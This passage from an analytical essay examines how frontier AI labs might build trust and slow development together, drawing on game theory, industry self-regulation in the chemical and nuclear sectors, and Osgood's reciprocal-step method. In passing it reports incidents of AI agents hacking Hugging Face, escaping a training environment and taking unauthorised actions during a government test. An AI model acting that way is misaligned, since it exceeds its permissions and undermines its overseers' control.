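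Inspectors can monitor only the chips they know about, and each chip would need special software or hardware. This monitoring also measures only computing power, so a lab could obey a limit on training and still improve its models by finding better methods. A complete halt to large training runs would therefore be easier to check than an agreement to slow AI progress to half its usual speed.

Inspections can still deter cheating if they are imperfect or delayed. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a lab that gave the next round 0.9 times the weight of the current one gained from cutting safety only until its rival noticed and retaliated. If noticing takes D rounds, the labs can still cooperate as long as 0.9 raised to the power D is at least 0.5, so the delay can be at most six rounds. This again assumes that no single round decides the race. Employees could shorten the delay, since any of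 the many people needed for a large secret project might report it.

### Two industries that policed themselves

American chemical companies and nuclear operators each set up their own safety programme after a disaster. Comparing the two programmes is a way to test which methods get the members of an industry to keep a promise to behave better.

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A few years later, the main American chemical trade association started Responsible Care, a programme that required members to adopt codes of conduct on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. By 1998 the association had 197 members, which made about 90% of basic chemicals in the United States. But members reported on their own progress, and the association did not expel companies that fell short.

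King and Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using federal records of toxic releases from about 1,500 chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. After allowing for the size and type of their plants, they found that members polluted more than similar companies outside the programme and reduced their pollution more slowly. Pollution fell across the industry, but Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

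Companies with poor records may have had the most to gain from joining an industry self-regulation programme, because membership made them look responsible. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, calls this adverse selection. These companies could then benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work it required. AI labs could use a standards body in the same way if it admitted them without checking their practices.

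Using data from 1988 to 2001, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated in 2013 that taking part in Responsible Care raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16%. In a companion study, they found that it reduced accidents by about two thirds. Members seem to have kept the promises that also protected themselves. An explosion destroys the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours, and this is one likely reason for the difference.

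The nuclear operators had more success. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Every company that runs an American nuclear power plant belongs to it, and NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* counts 27 members. About every two years, INPO sends a team of inspectors, including experienced staff from other operators, to each plant and grades it.

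In 1980 a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year. By the early 2000s, most had none in a typical year. Reactors also went from producing about 56% of their maximum possible output to about 90%. Some of this improvement came from tighter federal rules after Three Mile Island and from better-run companies later buying many of the plants. Every operator joined INPO, so researchers also cannot compare members with non-members, as King and Lenox did for Responsible Care. The evidence that INPO worked is therefore weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care did not reduce pollution.

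According to a presentation published by CSIS, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and senior executives then gave it more authority. After that, it could take its complaints to a company's board and press for new managers or even a shutdown. Its grades also affect what operators pay for insurance.

At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO's pressure succeeded only after the government had closed the plant. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then condemned the company's recovery plans as inadequate, and the company's top executives left the following year.

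| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who checked members | Mostly the members themselves | INPO staff and people from other operators |
| Penalty for poor work | Very little | Higher insurance costs and pressure on executives |
| Who paid for a member's accident | That member | All operators, above a certain amount |
| Government's role | Regulated pollution but did not enforce the codes | Inspected plants separately and could close them |
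| Competition between members | Direct | Limited, since most served their own regions |

INPO's most unusual advantage is shared liability. Under federal law, if an accident at one reactor causes more damage than its own insurance covers, every operator must help pay, now up to about $160 million for each reactor it owns. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, calls this a "suicide pact" and says it would be nearly impossible for a plant outside INPO to get insurance. Careful operators therefore have a strong reason to want inspections with real consequences, since they may have to pay for a careless operator's accident.

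The chemical industry later copied part of this, and by 2002 it had introduced a mandatory security programme with outside verification. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, from the Tuck School of Business, credits King and Lenox's work with helping to improve Responsible Care, and concludes that effective programmes need impartial checks and pressure from outside the industry.

Government pressure can also weaken. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* reports that the NRC plans fewer inspections of power plants, partly because officials consider the industry's own safety culture very strong. In 1991 GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. If the NRC starts to use them that way, INPO will lose some of the outside threat that helped at Peach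 Bottom.

The AI labs' planned authority would have a small membership like INPO's, and a disaster at one lab could bring harsh rules for all of them. But a lab could also gain customers when a rival has problems, and it does not have to pay for the rival's accidents. A law could require every frontier developer to help pay for damage caused by any one of them, perhaps in proportion to its computing power. Each lab would then have a financial reason to want its rivals inspected, and to accept inspection itself in return.

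## Building trust by small, costly steps

No court or regulator can yet make every frontier developer slow down together. But a lab that wants its rivals to slow down can make a small concession first and invite them to match it. It then takes a larger step if they do and stops if they don't.

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed this method for the Cold War in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He compared the arms race to two men standing on a seesaw. When one steps outwards, the other must too, and each step makes the balance harder to keep. But either man can take a small step back towards the middle without tipping the board, then wait for the other to follow.

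Osgood called his method graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. A country would announce each step in advance, carry it out on schedule and make it easy for the other side to check, while keeping enough weapons to defend itself. Osgood expected the other side to suspect a trick, so he wanted the country to keep taking small steps for a while even if the other side didn't reciprocate. It would take bigger steps only after it got a response.

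In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev responded by announcing a halt to production of strategic bombers, and in August the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning most kinds of nuclear test. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated this as a trial of ideas like Osgood's. It was an easy trial, because the United States had finished a large series of tests the year before and gave up little by waiting.

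### How much a step should cost

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd explained that steps that give up little often fail to build trust, because an insincere country will take them too if that gets the other side to lower its guard. A step is a costly signal only if an insincere country would be unwilling to take it. But it must also be small enough for a sincere country to risk without knowing whether the other side will reciprocate.

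When Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in 1985, American officials objected that the Soviets had just finished a round of tests, and the United States kept testing. In December 1988 he promised to cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops and to withdraw tank divisions from Eastern Europe. In Kydd's account, large concessions like this one persuaded Western governments that the Soviet Union had changed.

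The assurance game with a trust threshold of two thirds shows how large a step should be. Suppose each of two labs thinks the other is 60% likely to be sincere. A sincere lab scores 4 if both keep up safety work and 2 if both cut it. An insincere lab always cuts safety work, and scores 3 if its rival keeps it up and 2 if its rival also cuts it. Since 60% is below the threshold, both labs will cut safety work even if both are sincere.

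Now suppose the first lab takes a costly step and offers to keep up its safety work if the rival takes one too. A sincere lab has a 60% chance of raising its score from 2 to 4, an average gain of 1.2. An insincere lab has a 60% chance of raising its score from 2 to 3, an average gain of 0.6. A step that lowers the lab's score by between 0.6 and 1.2 therefore makes sense only if the lab is sincere.

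The rival has to give up more than the first lab did, because it already knows that answering will work. Answering is worth 2 to a sincere rival and 1 to an insincere one, so an answer shows sincerity only if the rival gives up between 1 and 2 to make it. If the first lab gives up 0.9 and the rival gives up 1.5, the first lab finishes with 3.1 and the rival with 2.5, which is more than either would get if both cut safety. If the rival doesn't answer, the first lab has lost 0.9 and can go back to cutting safety.

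The method fails if the gain from cheating is too large. If an insincere lab scored 5 by cutting safety while its rival did not, it would gain more by fooling the rival than a sincere lab would gain from cooperation. It would then be willing to take any step that a sincere lab would take. Only steps that harm an insincere lab more than a sincere one would be useful, such as letting in inspectors who could catch cheating.

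### A statement and two pauses

The *Pacing the Frontier* statement of July 2026 required very little of its signatories. More than 1,100 employees of frontier developers signed it, including Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development across the whole frontier, but did not promise to slow down themselves. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within hours.

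John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that labs may need to coordinate. Such common knowledge has some value in an assurance game, but a lab leader who did not intend to slow down could have signed just as easily.

OpenAI took a more costly step in August, after its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. The pause lasted two weeks for its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company also estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it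 covered.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, points out that OpenAI had already committed in its Preparedness Framework to pause development if a model reached a "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI had early evidence that its unreleased Astra model might have reached that level. By pausing, OpenAI was therefore partly keeping a promise, and a rival should count that in its favour.

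Anthropic did not match this step at first. It said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In one, its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a British government test.

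Each company was dealing with its own accidents when it paused, although the two pauses look like reciprocity. Nolan describes the companies as competing to appear more attentive to safety without losing customers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards group, told her that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

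### Letting outside evaluators in

Amodei's September offer to give outside evaluators employee-like access came closer to Osgood's method. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and considered them essential for checking any later promise to slow down. Coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then with authoritarian governments, would be harder.

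This step is riskier for an insincere lab than for a sincere one. A lab that means to keep its promises risks leaks and some embarrassment, while a lab that plans to train a forbidden model in secret risks getting caught. Altman's promise to follow carried no such risk for OpenAI until evaluators had the same access there.

Anthropic has begun to carry out its side. It said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had started to receive the access. Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

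The limits of the arrangement became clearer in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. The motive is reasonable, but it means rivals cannot examine much of the evidence and must trust METR instead.

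Some people doubt that METR deserves that trust. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and too many ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that industry sceptics think METR's ties to Anthropic would make it unacceptable to Anthropic's competitors.

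Anthropic replies that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it for money. It has also engaged the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Adding evaluators reduces reliance on METR but gives none of them power over Anthropic. That power matters less for building trust between labs than an accurate report does. A rival would also learn something if Anthropic suddenly withdrew the evaluators' access.

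### Two announcements on one day

The day before Amodei published his September essay, Altman told Fortune that he expected the heads of the leading labs to produce a joint safety plan. He declined to describe their private discussions, and it was unclear what a pact would require or who would monitor it (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). Eleven weeks later, on 30 November, Altman and Brockman were still asking the labs to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people.

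OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed loosening the limits as safety methods improved. According to Constantin, it did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it. OpenAI will give up nothing under the proposal until it names a limit that could stop one of its own models.

The post also mentioned a real sacrifice. OpenAI said that in September, after an agent escaped a training environment, it had paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". As in August, this followed an accident.

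On the same day, Amodei announced two steps that Anthropic was taking without an accident forcing it to. One was to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said that Anthropic would use the time mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company was prepared to delay pretraining further.

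The other step is an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days, to keep AI from improving itself faster than people can follow.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days far too little. If Anthropic is six model generations away from losing control of its AI, he reasons, the waits would add only 84 days, even if nobody made any progress during them. He compares Anthropic to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when he ought to stop the car.

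Researchers have also estimated the effect with a detailed model of AI progress. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) estimates the delay to two automation milestones, and Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence.

| Wait after each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
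|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The waits have a limited effect because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from models built by the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. But even the longest delay in the table is far shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September.

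Lifland still welcomes the 14-day wait, partly because it lets a lab practise the method. Since Osgood wanted first steps to be small, this is a good reply to Häggström, but only if longer waits follow.

Häggström's deeper objection is that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors must too. He thinks a company at risk of destroying the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever others do. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Roger Dearnaley defends Anthropic with made-up odds. If the company thinks there is an 80% chance of a good outcome when it builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance when anyone else does, then by its own estimate stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. The argument depends on Anthropic's belief that it is more careful than its rivals, which they may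 not share.

How much Anthropic sacrifices with the six-week delay is also disputed. Amodei called the sacrifice "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Both could be right if the delay holds back Anthropic's next product more than its research. But if Lifland is right about the research, a rival should not treat the delay as a six-week sacrifice.

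Another commenter asked whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between pretraining runs and would spend the time on later stages of training. American officials had the same suspicion about Gorbachev's test moratorium. A second commenter replied that employees would probably expose a fake pause. Evaluators could give a better answer, because Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that they would monitor measures such as how the company divides its computing power. With those figures for November to January, they could report whether the delay freed chips for safety work or for making other models more capable.

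### An answer in kind

The clearest exchange between rivals began in late November, when Pachocki published OpenAI's record of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as unsure of what comes next as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options, so lower is better. Researchers often report its logarithm, called pretraining loss.

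Pachocki proposed that labs adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and that no lab pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Publishing the scores had the drawback of giving competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", as Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own scores.

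On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's pretraining loss over time in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He said he was "responding in kind" and offered to work with others on shared measures. One lab had released information useful to a rival, and within weeks the rival had released the same kind of information. Neither had to do so because of an accident or a law. However, neither lab slowed its development, and outsiders cannot check the figures without access to the models.

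Kaplan agreed that loss is useful for research but doubted that it would make a good limit by itself. It leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. He also argued that labs could game the measure and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's figures support the objection. As Mowshowitz notes, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit on perplexity alone would have allowed nearly all of the progress between them. Pretraining has improved quickly since then, so a limit would restrict OpenAI more now. Scores from different companies are hard to compare, because the companies test on different text and split it into tokens differently.

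In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that open-weight models with the same perplexity still improved about 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall. If that holds for the leading labs, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, because labs under a limit would put more effort into other methods.

Perplexity has an advantage over computing power, the measure several existing laws use, because it also reflects gains from better pretraining methods. An agreement could combine a perplexity limit with tests of what finished models can do. That would make the agreement harder to game but would give the labs more to dispute.

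### Why the steps have convinced few people

Olson reported in September that few people really trust the AI industry, or the safety advocates who come from inside it. Anthropic was about to seek roughly $100 billion from investors while warning that its technology might destroy humanity. Critics also thought a slowdown arranged by the leading labs could freeze their lead in place. The investor Gavin Baker accepted that Amodei was sincere, but said his proposals would also be good for Anthropic's business.

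By Kydd's reasoning, Baker's point is more damaging than an accusation of lying, because a company that profits from a step would take it whether or not it was sincere, so others can't infer its intentions from the step. The White House and Beijing both dismissed the September proposals, partly for similar reasons. Olson still called the agreement of four leading labs a huge leap forward.

Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees only in part, since he thinks the company sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice.

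Amodei also describes a way for good practices to spread between companies that don't trust each other. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practices drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. This may make the industry safer, but a lab that copies a rival's precaution to attract staff has not shown that it would slow down if it trusted the rival.

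### What real reciprocity would look like

By early December, the record was as follows.

| Step | Cost to the company | Can outsiders check it? | Did a rival answer? | Carried out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July statement | Almost none | Yes | Both leading labs endorsed it | Yes, but it promised no slowdown |
| Pauses in training (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Weeks of some training | Mostly from the companies' accounts | Both paused, after their own accidents | Yes |
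| Outside evaluators (Anthropic) | Some secrecy | Partly, through METR's reports | Altman promised to follow | Begun in October |
| Call for shared limits (OpenAI) | None yet | There is no limit to check | Kaplan offered to work on measures | Only proposed |
| 14-day wait (Anthropic) | Small | Evaluators could | Too early to tell | Announced |
| Six-week delay (Anthropic) | Disputed | Evaluators could | Too early to tell | Under way |
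| Publishing perplexity (OpenAI) | Some secrecy | Not without access to the models | Anthropic published its own figures | Yes |

Real reciprocity would mean that the labs matched each other's sacrifices of speed as well as information. OpenAI might adopt the 14-day wait and let evaluators confirm that it complied. Anthropic could then extend its own wait to 30 days and say that it would return to 14 if OpenAI did not follow within three months. If OpenAI did follow, both labs could move to 60 days and invite Google DeepMind to join. Each lab could also admit at least one evaluator chosen by its rival, which would answer the complaint that labs pick their friends.

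Timing would help to distinguish reciprocity from coincidence. A company's step is more convincing as a response to a rival's if it comes soon afterward, when the company has had no accident and is not about to sell shares. However, regular exchanges of this kind could strengthen the antitrust lawsuit against the labs.

Such an exchange would test whether distrust is holding the labs back. If Anthropic lengthened its wait only after OpenAI had matched the previous one, its behaviour would depend on its rival's reliability, as the claim predicts. If Anthropic lengthened its wait whatever OpenAI did, its own view of the danger would explain more than distrust. And if evaluators confirmed that OpenAI had matched the 14 days but Anthropic still refused to wait longer, Anthropic could not easily keep blaming its rivals.
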